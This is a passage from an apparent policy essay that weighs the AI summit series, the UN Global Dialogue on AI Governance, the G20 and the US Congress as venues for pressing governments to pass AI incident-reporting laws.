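AI has no meeting quite like the nuclear summits, where each leader had to arrive with something to announce.

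The closest AI equivalent to the Nuclear Security Summits is the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where the United States and China signed the same declaration. Later summits took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and Switzerland plans to host the next one in Geneva in 2027. These summits have produced joint statements and company pledges, but governments don't report back on what they promised at the previous summit. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. A rating published a few weeks before the Geneva summit would give journalists a list of missing laws to ask each delegation about.

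The United Nations also began a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026, with a session planned for New York in 2027. Every country can attend, so the dialogue suits a table of countries that don't host developers. It suits the hosts less well because the US government opposes giving the UN a role in governing AI.

The G20 looks more promising because its members include the United States, China, Britain, France and the EU, and their leaders meet every year. Britain will chair it in 2027. A government preparing to lead a discussion of AI would not want a score of zero, and it could raise that score to 25 with a short law requiring developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

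In the United States, Congress matters more than any summit. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive and companies would have to report more kinds of incident. President Trump could still veto it, but if the new version becomes law and covers break-ins that hurt nobody, the United States would be the first of the four countries to get a "yes" on the question that all of them now fail.
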